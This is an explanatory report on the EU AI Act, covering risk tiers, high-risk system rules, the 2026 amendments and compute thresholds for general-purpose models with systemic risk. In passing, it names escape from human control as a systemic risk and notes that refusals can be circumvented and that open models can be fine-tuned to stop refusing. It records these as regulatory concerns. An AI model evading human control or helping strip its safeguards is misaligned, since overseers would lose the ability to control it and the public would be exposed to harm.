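# The EU AI Act, international AI safety standards and catastrophic risk

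## What the AI Act and technical standards are, and what counts as frontier risk

The Artificial Intelligence Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on AI. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages up to August 2028. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes it as the first comprehensive legal framework on AI worldwide. The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha observes in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council* that regulators elsewhere have mostly issued ethics guidelines and non-binding recommendations, while the EU opted for binding rules.

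The Act covers public and private organisations inside and outside the EU if they supply or use AI there. A Californian developer is covered once it offers a model to customers in the EU. According to the European Commission's FAQ, the Act does not cover research and prototyping before release, or systems designed exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Most duties fall on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model or system and supplies it under their own name. Many of these duties begin when the provider first makes the model or system available in the EU, which the Act calls placing it on the market. An organisation that uses someone else's system, such as a bank that buys a screening tool, is a deployer and has lighter duties.

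### A law built like the rules for lifts and toys

The Act is structured like EU product-safety law, in which legislators set essential requirements. These state what a product must achieve but leave out technical details such as the thickness of a lift cable. Committees of experts, many of them from industry, then write technical standards, which are documents that set out an agreed way of building, measuring, testing or managing something. Following the standards gives a manufacturer a worked-out route to compliance. A manufacturer may take another route, but must then show that the product meets the same requirements.

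The AI Act requires, among other things, that high-risk AI systems be accurate and robust and that people can oversee them. It leaves technical standards to set out how to measure accuracy and how much is enough in, for example, a tool that reads X-rays. The European Commission defends this division as flexible, because the law fixes the result while industry-driven standards and codes of practice can change with the technology. Harmonised standards, the European ones written at the Commission's request, also provide a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume a system that meets them complies with the law unless someone shows otherwise.

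### The four tiers

The legislators sorted AI systems into four tiers, mostly by what people use them for. At the top are uses that the Act bans outright. Social scoring is one: rating people on their behaviour or character and treating them worse for it. The European Commission counts nine banned practices in all. Besides social scoring they are

- harmful manipulation and deception;
- harmful exploitation of people's vulnerabilities;
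- predicting that an individual will commit a crime (on profiling alone);
- untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases;
- emotion recognition at work and in education;
- sorting people by biometric data to infer such things as race or religion;
- live facial recognition and similar identification by police in public spaces, with narrow exceptions;
- generating sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material.

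*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, added the last entry. The entry consists of two prohibitions, both in effect since 2 December 2026. One covers realistic images, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, made without explicit consent, and the other covers child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the ban by supplying a tool meant for making such material, such as a "nudification" app. The provider of an ordinary image generator can also break it if such output is foreseeable and reproducible and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards, such as filters on requests and output. Deployers break it only if they set out to make the material.

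The rule on ordinary image generators is unusual in this part of the Act because it depends on what users can foreseeably produce with a system and how well the provider has guarded against it. Most of the tier scheme depends on the purpose the provider declares. Legislators could conceivably regulate dangerous abilities in very capable models in much the same way, although they wrote this rule with harm to individuals in mind.

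The tier below covers high-risk systems, such as CV-sorting software. A system can be high-risk because its intended use is on a list of sensitive uses in eight areas, including employment, education, credit and policing (Annex III of the Act). It can also be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU safety law already regulates, or is itself such a product, as some medical software is (Annex I). High-risk systems are legal, but their providers must meet strict requirements before and after sale.

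The third tier carries transparency duties. People using a chatbot, for example, must know that they are dealing with a machine. Makers of systems that generate images, sound, video or text must also mark the output as artificial in a machine-readable form. These duties have applied since 2 August 2026, with a grace period until 2 December 2026 for marking output from systems already on sale, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Most AI systems, including spam filters, fall into the bottom tier, which covers everything else and adds no obligations of this kind.

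### Models, systems and a late addition

All four tiers apply to AI systems. The European Commission's *Article 3*, an online copy of the Act's list of terms, defines an AI system broadly, as a machine-based system with some autonomy that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. A model is the trained component inside a system. OpenAI's ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines a GPT model, which produces the answers, with an interface, filters and standing instructions.

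The difference matters because one model can be part of thousands of systems. The same language model may answer a bank's customers, draft a lawyer's letters and rank job applicants, but only the ranking tool would ordinarily be high-risk. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *General-purpose AI models* that when a company builds a general-purpose model into a high-risk system, the rules for high-risk systems apply to the result. Under Recital 97 of the Act, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a developer that sells a product built on its own model has the duties that apply to models as well as those that apply to systems.

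The Commission's 2021 proposal had the risk tiers but no chapter on general-purpose models. This gap became awkward because a scheme that classifies software by its intended purpose is hard to apply when the maker intends it for almost anything. The Council, which represents the governments of the member states, adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after OpenAI released ChatGPT. The European Parliament adopted its own on 14 June 2023. The two institutions reached a deal that December, and after formal votes the Act was published in the EU's Official Journal on 12 July 2024, according to the chronology at European Sources Online.

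Lawmakers added a chapter on general-purpose models during the legislative process. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, summarizes the finished law as regulating systems according to their risks and general-purpose models according to their capabilities. Every provider of a general-purpose model has duties on documentation and copyright, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act identifies initially by the computing power used to train them, must also assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risk.

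### Everyday harm and frontier risk

Everyday harm is harm to particular people from ordinary use of AI. Suppose an employer's CV-sorting tool has learned to mark down applicants with a career break, and it rejects a woman who would otherwise have got an interview. She loses a chance at the job and may never find out why. The European Commission gives unfair hiring decisions as a main reason for the law, since people often cannot tell how an AI system reached its result. Such harm can become large when a tool handles millions of applications. It also leaves evidence, so an auditor can compare the applicants the tool rejected with those it passed, the provider can correct the fault, and a court can award compensation.

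Frontier risk is the risk of catastrophic harm from the most capable AI models of the day. Catastrophic harm here means mass casualties, the collapse of vital services, or a lasting loss of human control over AI. For example, a very capable model might help a small group make and spread a dangerous pathogen, which the group could not have done unaided. No provider would list this as an intended use, a single success could be catastrophic, and no corrective order afterwards would undo the harm.

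The two examples also differ in how easily their risk can be estimated. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. An auditor can work out both for the CV tool from its past decisions. There is no series of past cases for the pathogen, so estimates have to rely on tests of the model and expert judgement, and reasonable people will reach very different results.

The Act uses the term "systemic risk", which overlaps heavily with frontier risk but is not identical to it. The European Commission describes systemic risk as the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. Its examples are chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, large and sophisticated cyberattacks, escape from human control, and the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs. Such distortion could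 do wide damage to public life and still fall well short of catastrophe.

Catastrophic harm does not require a frontier model. A modest system that controls a region's electricity or water could fail disastrously, and the Act covers that case through its high-risk rules. The word "frontier" is also awkward because it describes a model's position relative to other models. A model that led the field in 2024 is far behind in December 2026, but it can still give a weapon-maker any help it could give in 2024.

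### Who does what

Several bodies share the work of writing and applying these rules.

- The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposes laws, requests standards and has sole authority over general-purpose models.
- The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises those models and, since the 2026 amendments, many systems that a company builds on its own model, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines.
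- The European Artificial Intelligence Board brings together representatives of the member states to advise and coordinate.
- The scientific panel consists of independent experts who advise the AI Office and whom national authorities can also consult.
- National market surveillance authorities police most other AI systems in their own countries.
- Notified bodies are independent assessors that check certain high-risk systems before sale.
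- CEN and CENELEC, the European committees for general and for electrotechnical standardisation, write the harmonised standards.

### The timetable, and why legislators fixed the dates

The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025. The other main dates, as they stand after the 2026 amendments, are these.

| Date | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models |
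| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement of those duties, including the Commission's power to fine; most of the Act's remaining rules |
| 2 August 2027 | Deadline for general-purpose models already on the market before 2 August 2025 |
| 2 December 2027 | Rules for high-risk systems on the list of sensitive uses |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk systems in products that EU safety law already covers |

The high-risk rules were originally due in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for products, but the EU postponed them because preparations were running late. The Commission had asked CEN and CENELEC for standards by April 2025, but they missed that deadline and an extended one in August 2025, according to European Parliament Research. Many member states were also late in setting up the authorities that would apply the rules. In the preamble to the amending regulation, the European Parliament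 and Council cited both delays as reasons for the postponement and added that keeping the original schedule risked significantly increasing implementation costs.

The Commission also had a political motive for the amendments, which it proposed as part of a wider drive to cut regulatory burdens and make European companies more competitive. *Digital Omnibus on AI*, by the parliamentary researcher Maria Niestadt (2026), reports the Commission's estimate that the later dates alone would save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. The Commission carried out no separate impact assessment because it considered the changes technical. Some disputed that description, and the consumer organisation BEUC was among those who objected to the delay.

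In its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the European Commission first tied the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards or other support tools, rather than to fixed dates. Once the Commission had confirmed that these were ready, companies would have had six months for the listed uses and twelve months for products. The rules would have applied by December 2027 at the latest for the listed uses and by August 2028 for products.

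Opinion on this floating start was divided, even within industry. SME United, which represents small firms, wanted the start linked to standards because its members would need them to comply. CCIA Europe, a trade association for technology companies, preferred fixed dates. So did Ireland, which told the Council of the EU in February 2026 that a predictable timeline was essential for legal certainty. Parliament's committees also backed fixed dates in March, according to the European Parliament's *MEPs support postponement of certain rules on artificial intelligence*, and negotiators kept them. Parliament approved the text in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* announcement. The Council approved it on 29 June. The regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first of the high-risk rules had been due to apply.

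The legislators made the start dates certain by fixing them at the latest dates the Commission had proposed. The rules will not start sooner if the standards arrive early, and companies will have to comply without standards if they are late again. By October 2026 one harmonised standard had come out, on quality management, and European Parliament Research listed the rest as still in development. Legal 500 advises companies not to plan on a further extension. That seems prudent, though the 2024 Act also set fixed dates, which were later postponed.

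The postponement did not affect the chapter on general-purpose models, so as of December 2026 the duties aimed at systemic risk are in force and the Commission can fine companies that breach them. The high-risk rules that would protect a rejected job applicant are still a year away.

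## Rules for high-risk AI systems

Article 6 of the Act sets out two routes into the high-risk class: products under Annex I and sensitive uses under Annex III. The fullest guide to both is the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which it issued for comment in May.

### Products and listed uses

Annex I covers lifts, toys, medical devices, gas appliances, vehicles and many other products. An AI system that is one of these products, or a safety component of one, becomes high-risk only if the product law provides for an outside body to assess the product before sale.

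A component can count as a safety component even if its maker sells it for another reason. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* (2026) describes software that tunes combustion in a household gas appliance. The maker may advertise lower fuel bills, but the Commission treats the software as a safety component because a failure could produce carbon monoxide or start a fire. Most smart-home devices do not count, because their failure would only cause discomfort or a higher bill.

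Under Annex III, by contrast, a system in one of the eight areas is high-risk only if its particular use is listed. The examples below come from the Commission's draft and the Act.

| Area | High-risk | Not on the list |
|---|---|---|
| Biometrics | Matching faces in a crowd against a database | Checking a traveller's face against their own passport |
| Critical infrastructure | Controlling fire alarms in a cloud computing centre | Predicting the load on a network |
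| Education | Grading that counts towards a final mark | Giving feedback during a course |
| Employment | Ranking candidates for a job | Helping a candidate tailor their own CV |
| Essential services | Scoring a person's creditworthiness | Scoring a company's from its accounts |
| Law enforcement | Estimating someone's risk of becoming a crime victim | An accounting firm's own money-laundering checks |
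| Migration and borders | Assessing the risk posed by someone seeking entry | Verifying travel documents |
| Justice and elections | Helping a judge to interpret the law | Anonymising judgments |

Some systems have a listed use but do only minor work within it, and Article 6(3) lets these out. The provider must show that the system does at least one of four things:

- perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by grade level;
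- improve finished human work without changing its outcome;
- detect patterns in past decisions, such as a teacher's inconsistent marking, without replacing the human judgement;
- prepare for an assessment, for instance by indexing files.

There is no further test of how dangerous the system is. The provider makes the assessment itself, writes down its reasons and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities can overrule the provider and fine it if it misclassified a system to escape the rules.

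The filter never applies to systems that profile people, which means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their job performance. Most software that scores individuals does this, so in practice the filter mainly exempts clerical tools.

### Why the stated purpose decides

A system's intended purpose is the use that its provider specifies in the instructions, sales material and technical documentation. Providers have to classify a system and meet the requirements before its first sale, when nobody has used it and the stated purpose is one of the few things an authority can hold the provider to. A provider cannot avoid the high-risk class by promising that a human will make the final decision. The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, and adding it to a CV-ranking tool does not change the tool's intended purpose.

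Providers write their own descriptions, which is an obvious weakness. The European Commission's draft tries to address this. If a company presents a general-purpose assistant as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the assistant's purpose. A ban on using the product for recruitment in the terms of service will not help if the sales page shows it ranking applicants. A literal reading could bring many general assistants into the high-risk class, though their makers seem more likely to rewrite their materials.

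The Commission applies similar reasoning to agents, systems that carry out chains of actions with little supervision. Suppose one agent collects CVs, another summarises them and a third scores them. The provider cannot present the first two as harmless clerical tools if the combination influences who gets an interview. The Commission assesses the linked parts as one system, so none of them qualifies for the filter. This applies only if the parts together serve an intended high-risk purpose. The draft does not settle the harder case of an agent that ends up performing a sensitive task its provider neither intended nor advertised.

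The draft guidelines do not bind anyone yet, and even the final version will not bind the Court of Justice, which has final authority to interpret the Act. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high-risk guidelines* (2026) reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of 2026, but none appears to have been published by early December. The Commission will have to revise the draft because the legislators changed the definition of a safety component in July.

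### What a high-risk system must have

Articles 9 to 15 set requirements for the system, and Article 17 adds one for the company behind it.

The first obligation is risk management, which Article 9 requires the provider to continue for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate them under both normal use and foreseeable misuse, and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. It must also test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set beforehand, and consider whether the system is likely to harm children or other vulnerable groups. The duty to manage risk covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design or by giving users adequate technical information.

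The data used to train and test the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors. Providers must check the data for biases and correct them. They must also draw up technical documentation that authorities can use to judge compliance. The system must log events automatically so that someone can later reconstruct what happened, and providers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

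The provider must give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy, its known limits and the circumstances in which it may become dangerous. The provider must also design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers should be able to understand the system's output, avoid trusting it too readily, override a result and stop the system.

One article of the Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Robustness may require backups or a way to fail safely, and cybersecurity includes defence against attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data. Finally, the provider needs a quality management system, which sets out written procedures and responsibilities for continuing to meet all these requirements. This is the only requirement that already has a published harmonised standard, EN 18286.

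### Checking before sale and watching afterwards

Conformity assessment is the procedure by which a provider shows that its system meets these requirements. For most entries in Annex III, the provider does this alone. It checks its own quality system and documentation, signs a declaration, attaches the CE mark and registers the system. The 2026 amending regulation confirms that only the biometric entries can involve an outside assessor, and even for those, a provider that has fully applied harmonised standards may assess itself.

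AI in Annex I products generally goes through the assessment the product law prescribes, with the AI requirements added. Some product laws let a manufacturer skip the outside assessor if it follows harmonised standards. A manufacturer of a high-risk product keeps that option only if it has also applied harmonised standards or equivalent Commission specifications that cover all the AI requirements. Nobody could use the option today, because most of those standards are still unwritten.

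After selling a high-risk system, the provider must follow a monitoring plan, collect data on how the system performs and use the findings in risk management. The provider must correct, withdraw or recall a system that does not comply. A substantial modification requires a new conformity assessment.

### A CV-sorting tool from start to finish

Suppose a software company builds a recruitment tool on another developer's large language model. The tool reads CVs, scores each one against the job description and shows recruiters the top five candidates. A supermarket chain buys it.

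The company's software is clearly high-risk. It filters applications and evaluates candidates, which are both on the list of high-risk employment uses, and the exemption is unavailable because the scores amount to profiling. Recruiters may ignore the ranking, but the European Commission considers it enough that the output appreciably influences the decision. The exemption would have applied if the software only arranged interviews or confirmed professional qualifications against an official register.

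The software company is the provider and must do nearly all the work. For example, it has to consider whether the tool marks down people with career breaks, set a threshold for acceptable differences between groups, and test the tool against that threshold. It may process sensitive data such as ethnicity for this purpose if no other data will do and strict safeguards are in place. It is less clear how far the data rules apply to the text used to train the language model, because the software company probably never saw that text. Once satisfied, the company certifies its own tool.

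The model's developer has not supplied a high-risk system, so these requirements do not apply to it directly. It has the separate duties of a general-purpose model provider. It must also agree in writing with the software company on what information, technical access and help it will give. In 2026 the European Parliament and Council added AI models to this rule by name and made breaches punishable by fines. They exempted suppliers of open-source tools and components, but not suppliers of open-source general-purpose models. It is hard to see how a developer that publishes a model for anyone to download could sign an agreement with every user.

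The supermarket chain is the deployer. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight, keep the logs it controls, and tell applicants that it uses the tool. A rejected applicant whom the decision significantly affects can ask the chain to explain the tool's role. The chain would not normally have to assess the effect on fundamental rights. As Smuha notes, that duty falls on public authorities and on deployers that use AI to judge creditworthiness or set insurance prices. A city council that bought the same tool would have to make the assessment.

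If the chain skips the software company and sets up a general-purpose assistant itself to rank applicants, it becomes the provider, because it has given the assistant a high-risk purpose. It then takes on all of a provider's obligations. The assistant's original maker must hand over documentation, explain known failures and give technical access for testing, unless it clearly specified that its product must not be turned into a high-risk system. If it did, it has no duty to help, and the chain must certify a system whose workings it cannot see.

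If the model's developer instead sells its own recruitment tool, the AI Office supervises that tool in place of a national authority.

Monitoring continues after the sale. If the developer replaces the underlying model, the scores may change, so the software company has to test again and may need to repeat the conformity assessment.

### An AI component on the electricity grid

The high-risk rules come closest to addressing catastrophic harm where they cover AI that helps run vital services. Annex III lists AI systems used as safety components in digital infrastructure, road traffic and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. According to the Act's preamble, these systems are high-risk because their failure could endanger life and health on a large scale.

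A controller might disconnect blocks of customers when electricity supply falls short, to keep the rest of the network from collapsing. If it fails to act, or acts wrongly, a region could lose power, including its water pumps and hospitals. The controller directly limits physical damage, so it fits the Commission's description of a safety component. Under the draft, it is high-risk only if a member state has designated the operator as critical under a separate EU directive.

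The grid controller's provider must meet the same requirements as the CV tool's provider, and it also certifies its own product. The grid operator has the ordinary duties of a deployer but does not have to carry out a fundamental rights assessment, because Article 27 exempts critical infrastructure. A national authority supervises the controller even if one company made both the system and the general-purpose model inside it. The requirements leave room for greater care, since the appropriate level of robustness is far higher for a grid than for a hiring tool. But the Act does not require an outside assessor for the controller, despite the higher stakes. The lack of one matters less for the CV tool, because an auditor can still find a fault afterwards, whereas the grid controller's first serious failure might be a blackout.

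Many other grid tools escape the class altogether. In the draft, the European Commission excludes software that

- forecasts demand;
- warns the control room of impending outages;
- guards the network solely against cyberattack;
- makes short-term forecasts of grid imbalances, for example every 15 minutes.

The last exclusion is the most surprising, because the Commission accepts that a malfunction could mislead operators and traders, affect grid stability and disrupt supply, but finds no direct link between the software and the harm. It also treats anomaly-detection software as high-risk when it supports decisions on load distribution or shutdown, but not when it detects anomalies for a human operator to check. A provider would struggle to tell these uses apart. Because separate nuclear law applies, safety components in nuclear plants are also excluded, except those in the plants' electrical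 parts.

For critical infrastructure, the high-risk category covers only components that directly protect equipment and people, but a large blackout could just as easily begin with a bad forecast that several operators trusted at once.

### What the 2026 amendments changed

Two months after the Commission's draft, the European Parliament and Council adopted a new definition of a safety component that affects these cases. It excludes AI used solely for non-safety aspects of convenience, efficiency, performance or quality control, but still covers any system whose failure would endanger health and safety. The gas-appliance software therefore probably remains high-risk, and some grid forecasting tools that the draft treated as exempt may be high-risk too.

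The largest structural change was to the rules for machinery. Until July, an industrial robot with an AI safety function faced both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The legislators moved machinery to the part of Annex I where the AI Act applies mostly through the product law. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational-risk body EUROGIP, explains that the main technical requirements for high-risk AI will go directly into the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them through delegated acts, which are detailed rules that it adopts itself, and these must apply by August 2028. The Commission must also specify by August 2027 where other product laws already give equal protection, so that manufacturers can drop the matching AI Act duties.

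Other changes reduce paperwork. Small and mid-sized companies get a simplified form for technical documentation, and providers that use the filter have less to enter in the database. The Commission will publish a template for monitoring plans as guidance, whereas the 2024 Act would have made a template compulsory.

The high-risk rules do not cover systems already on sale before the starting date unless their design later changes significantly. Under the amending regulation, selling a single unit before that date exempts every later unit of the same type and model. Software built on frequently updated models may lose this exemption quickly, but a medical device with a fixed design could keep it for years. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

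The arguments for easing the rules concern duplication and readiness. The European Parliament and Council cite the delays that led to the postponement and argue that the old definition risked including systems with no real bearing on safety. They maintain that the level of protection stays the same. *AI Omnibus Implementation Rollbacks*, a critical account from the London think tank BISI, credits the regulation with resolving the double regulation of machinery but calls the package a retreat from the EU's habit of regulating first.

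The argument for relief looks sound for machinery, provided the delegated acts arrive on time and carry over the substance of the AI Act. The EU's record with supporting documents for this law gives some reason for doubt. Avoiding duplication is a weaker reason to protect existing designs, since a CV tool on sale in November 2027 may have no equivalent rules to follow.

### Dangers that no stated purpose reveals

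Classifying AI systems by purpose suits the harms that Annex III was written to address. A crude keyword filter can reject applicants as unfairly as the best language model, so a regulator can learn little about the risk from how capable the model is. Strict rules for every capable model would also burden millions of harmless uses in order to regulate a few sensitive ones.

Classifying systems by their intended purpose fails when the danger comes from what a model can do. A model that can help someone design a pathogen keeps that ability whether its provider sells it for writing emails or for tutoring chemistry students. Misuse is by definition outside the intended purpose. Risk management has to cover foreseeable misuse, but providers must carry out risk management only for systems that are already high-risk.

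The Commission's strict reading of vague marketing does not solve the problem either. Under that reading, a general assistant can be high-risk because its provider failed to exclude uses such as recruitment or credit scoring. But the list of high-risk uses does not include helping to make weapons, breaking into computers or evading human control. Loss of control fits a list of uses especially poorly, because a sufficiently capable agent with access to the right systems could cause it while working on a harmless assignment.

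The Commission reviews Annex III every year and can add uses to it. Under Article 7, each new use must fall within one of the eight existing areas and pose at least as much risk as the uses already listed. The Commission could therefore add another tool for managing the electricity grid, but the EU would have to amend the Act to add a model ability that can be used in every area.

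## How a model comes to be classed as posing systemic risk

For general-purpose models, the Act tests ability instead of intended purpose. Articles 51 and 52 put the most capable models in a separate class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Open-source models in this class lose their exemptions. Ability is hard to measure before a model is fully trained, so the law starts from how much computation the training will take, which developers know in advance.

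The fullest guide is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which are not binding but show how the Commission intends to enforce the rules. Commentary leaves it slightly unclear whether a newer version exists. Mayer Brown's client note *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to 18 July 2026 in one place and 28 April 2026 in another. These dates are probably mistakes, since the note describes the same threshold for general-purpose models as the 2025 text. In May 2026 the Commission's page for the guidelines still gave the date as 18 July 2025. In August 2026 the Latvian central bank's list of guidance, Latvijas Banka's *Guidelines for the application of the requirements of the Artificial Intelligence Act*, mentioned no revision.

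### Which models are general-purpose

The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays significant generality, competently performs a wide range of distinct tasks and can be integrated into many different systems. The European Commission considered it unfeasible to list the tasks, so it uses an indicative test with two parts. The model's training must have used more than 10²³ floating-point operations, and the model must be able to generate language (as text or speech), or images or video from text. A model's training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOPs) used to train it, where each operation is a single arithmetic step such as an addition or a multiplication.

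Training a model with a billion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, on a large amount of data takes roughly 10²³ computing operations. According to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*, the Commission first proposed a figure of 10²². It raised the figure tenfold after deciding that the smaller models among its reference examples were research projects by academics and non-profits, which the law was not meant to cover.

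The test has exceptions in both directions. A model that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10²⁴ FLOP, while an unusually versatile model below the threshold is. The class of general-purpose models was large from the start. Around July 2025, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*, the research institute Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above 10²³ FLOP and another 126 that might be.

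### The legal definition of systemic risk

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale across the value chain. The value chain is the sequence of companies that build on one another's products.

High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced models. An unfair CV-sorting tool lacks these, so it does not pose systemic risk, no matter how many people it rejects.

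The impact on the market can come from the model's reach or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The definition sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial loss.

The value-chain condition fits some dangers better than others. A security flaw in a model fits because every product built on the model may inherit it. One person using one chatbot to design a pathogen fits less obviously, but each product built on the model also inherits its ability to help, and the Commission lists biological attacks as an example of systemic risk.

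The definition is also relative. The European Commission expects the level that counts as high-impact to rise as the leading models improve, and does not tie it to fixed abilities. This suits a law that has to last, but it works badly for dangers that do not shrink when better models appear.

The legal scholar Samuel Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, argues that systemic risk is less a concrete threshold than a stand-in for what nobody yet knows about these models. That seems fair as a reading of the definition alone, since a provider could hardly tell from Article 3(65) whether its own model qualified. The second compute threshold addresses this problem.

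### Estimating a model's training compute

Under Article 51(2), the law presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP, a hundred times the threshold for general-purpose models. For most large language models, a short formula gives a good estimate:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Here C is the training compute, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Computing a prediction takes about 2 operations, one multiplication and one addition, and then working backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change takes about 4 more.

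For a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, the sum is

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP,

well over the line. Meta's Llama 3 405B is a real model of about this size. Austria's regulator RTR puts it at about 3.8 × 10²⁵, according to Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The table sets the 400-billion-parameter model beside a smaller hypothetical one and two real models from the Commission's guidelines.

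| Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute (FLOP) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.8 billion | 3.3 trillion | 7.5 × 10²² | Below both thresholds |
| 0.6 billion | 36 trillion | 1.3 × 10²³ | General-purpose |
| 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | General-purpose |
| 400 billion | 15 trillion | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | Presumed to pose systemic risk |

The 0.6-billion-parameter model exceeds the lower threshold while a model six times its size does not, because the smaller model's developer trained it on eleven times as much text.

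The formula holds for models that use all their parameters on every token. Many recent models use only a fraction of them at a time, and for these N should be roughly the number in use. Providers can also estimate compute from their hardware by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chips' peak speed and the average share of that speed achieved. On Nvidia's H100 chips running at half their peak speed, the 400-billion-parameter model would need about 20 million chip-hours. The European Commission accepts either method if the provider believes the result is accurate to within 30%.

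In general, all computation that adds to the model's abilities before release counts. If a developer generates 100 training examples in private and keeps the best 10, it must count the computation used to produce all 100. It can leave out safety testing, failed experiments whose results it discards, and the training of any other model that the new one learned from.

### Notification and rebuttal

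A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model reaching 10²⁵ FLOP or of learning that it will. Developers allocate computing power months ahead, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The notice can therefore be due long before the model is finished. It must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold must keep monitoring the total, because later training can push the model above it.

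The provider can argue in its notification that the model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. Most obviously, it could argue that the model falls short of the most advanced ones, citing benchmark results, achieved or forecast. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the European Commission will also consider how far the model exceeds the threshold. Because the definition is relative, the provider of a model only just over 10²⁵ in December 2026 would seem to have a decent case.

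Safeguards do not help the provider's argument. Even if the provider has trained its model to refuse questions about pathogens and added a filter, the Commission treats these measures as ways of managing a systemic risk that already exists. This rule is sensible because users can sometimes get round a refusal, and a thief who copied the model could remove the filter.

The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers its argument against classification. If the Commission rejects the argument, the duties apply from the moment the model met the condition. If the Commission accepts it, the model is no longer classed as posing systemic risk from the day the provider is told of the decision, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the underlying facts change substantially.

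### Designation by the Commission

The Commission can also class a model as posing systemic risk on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel. It must use the criteria in Annex XIII to find that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. Some of the criteria describe how the developer built the model. Paul, Weiss' *EU Commission Publishes Guidelines on General Purpose AI Obligations* gives as examples the number of parameters, the size of the data set, the training compute and the kinds of input and output. Others concern what the model can do, including its test results, level of autonomy and the tools it can use. The Commission notes in its answers on AI agents that autonomy or tool use can be decisive.

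The criteria in Annex XIII also include a model's reach. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once it is available to at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU, and the number of end users is a separate criterion. The Commission could therefore designate a model trained with much less than 10²⁵ FLOP. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, but only for reasons that have arisen since the decision.

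This route is largely untried. The Commission appointed the panel's members only in June 2026, and they held their second regular meeting on 23 November, according to the Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. No model appears to have been designated this way by early December.

If a provider fails to notify the Commission of a model as required, the Commission can still designate the model as posing systemic risk and can fine the provider for the failure.

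### Modifying someone else's model

Companies often train an existing model further, for example on legal documents. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model only if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, it checks whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the 400-billion-parameter model above, the threshold would be 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

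Developers often keep their training compute secret. If the modifier cannot find out or estimate the figure, the limit is a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ for a model with systemic risk. In this example, the original developer's secrecy would lower the limit to just over a quarter of what it would otherwise be.

Anyone who modifies a model that already poses systemic risk and passes the limit becomes the provider of a new model with systemic risk and must notify the European Commission. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not have foreseen the effects of such a large change. It set the limit as a fraction of the original model's training compute because larger models need more compute to train on the same amount of data, so a fixed number would treat modifiers of large and small models unequally. It concedes that few modifications currently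 reach the one-third limit.

Some dangerous modifications use far less compute than the one-third threshold. Anyone can download an openly released model and fine-tune it to stop refusing harmful requests, using a tiny fraction of the original compute. The Commission could still hold that such a change significantly altered the systemic risk, since the threshold is only indicative. But an anonymous modifier is unlikely to notify the Commission, so in practice the original developer has to consider such modifications before releasing the model.

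### How well compute tracks dangerous ability

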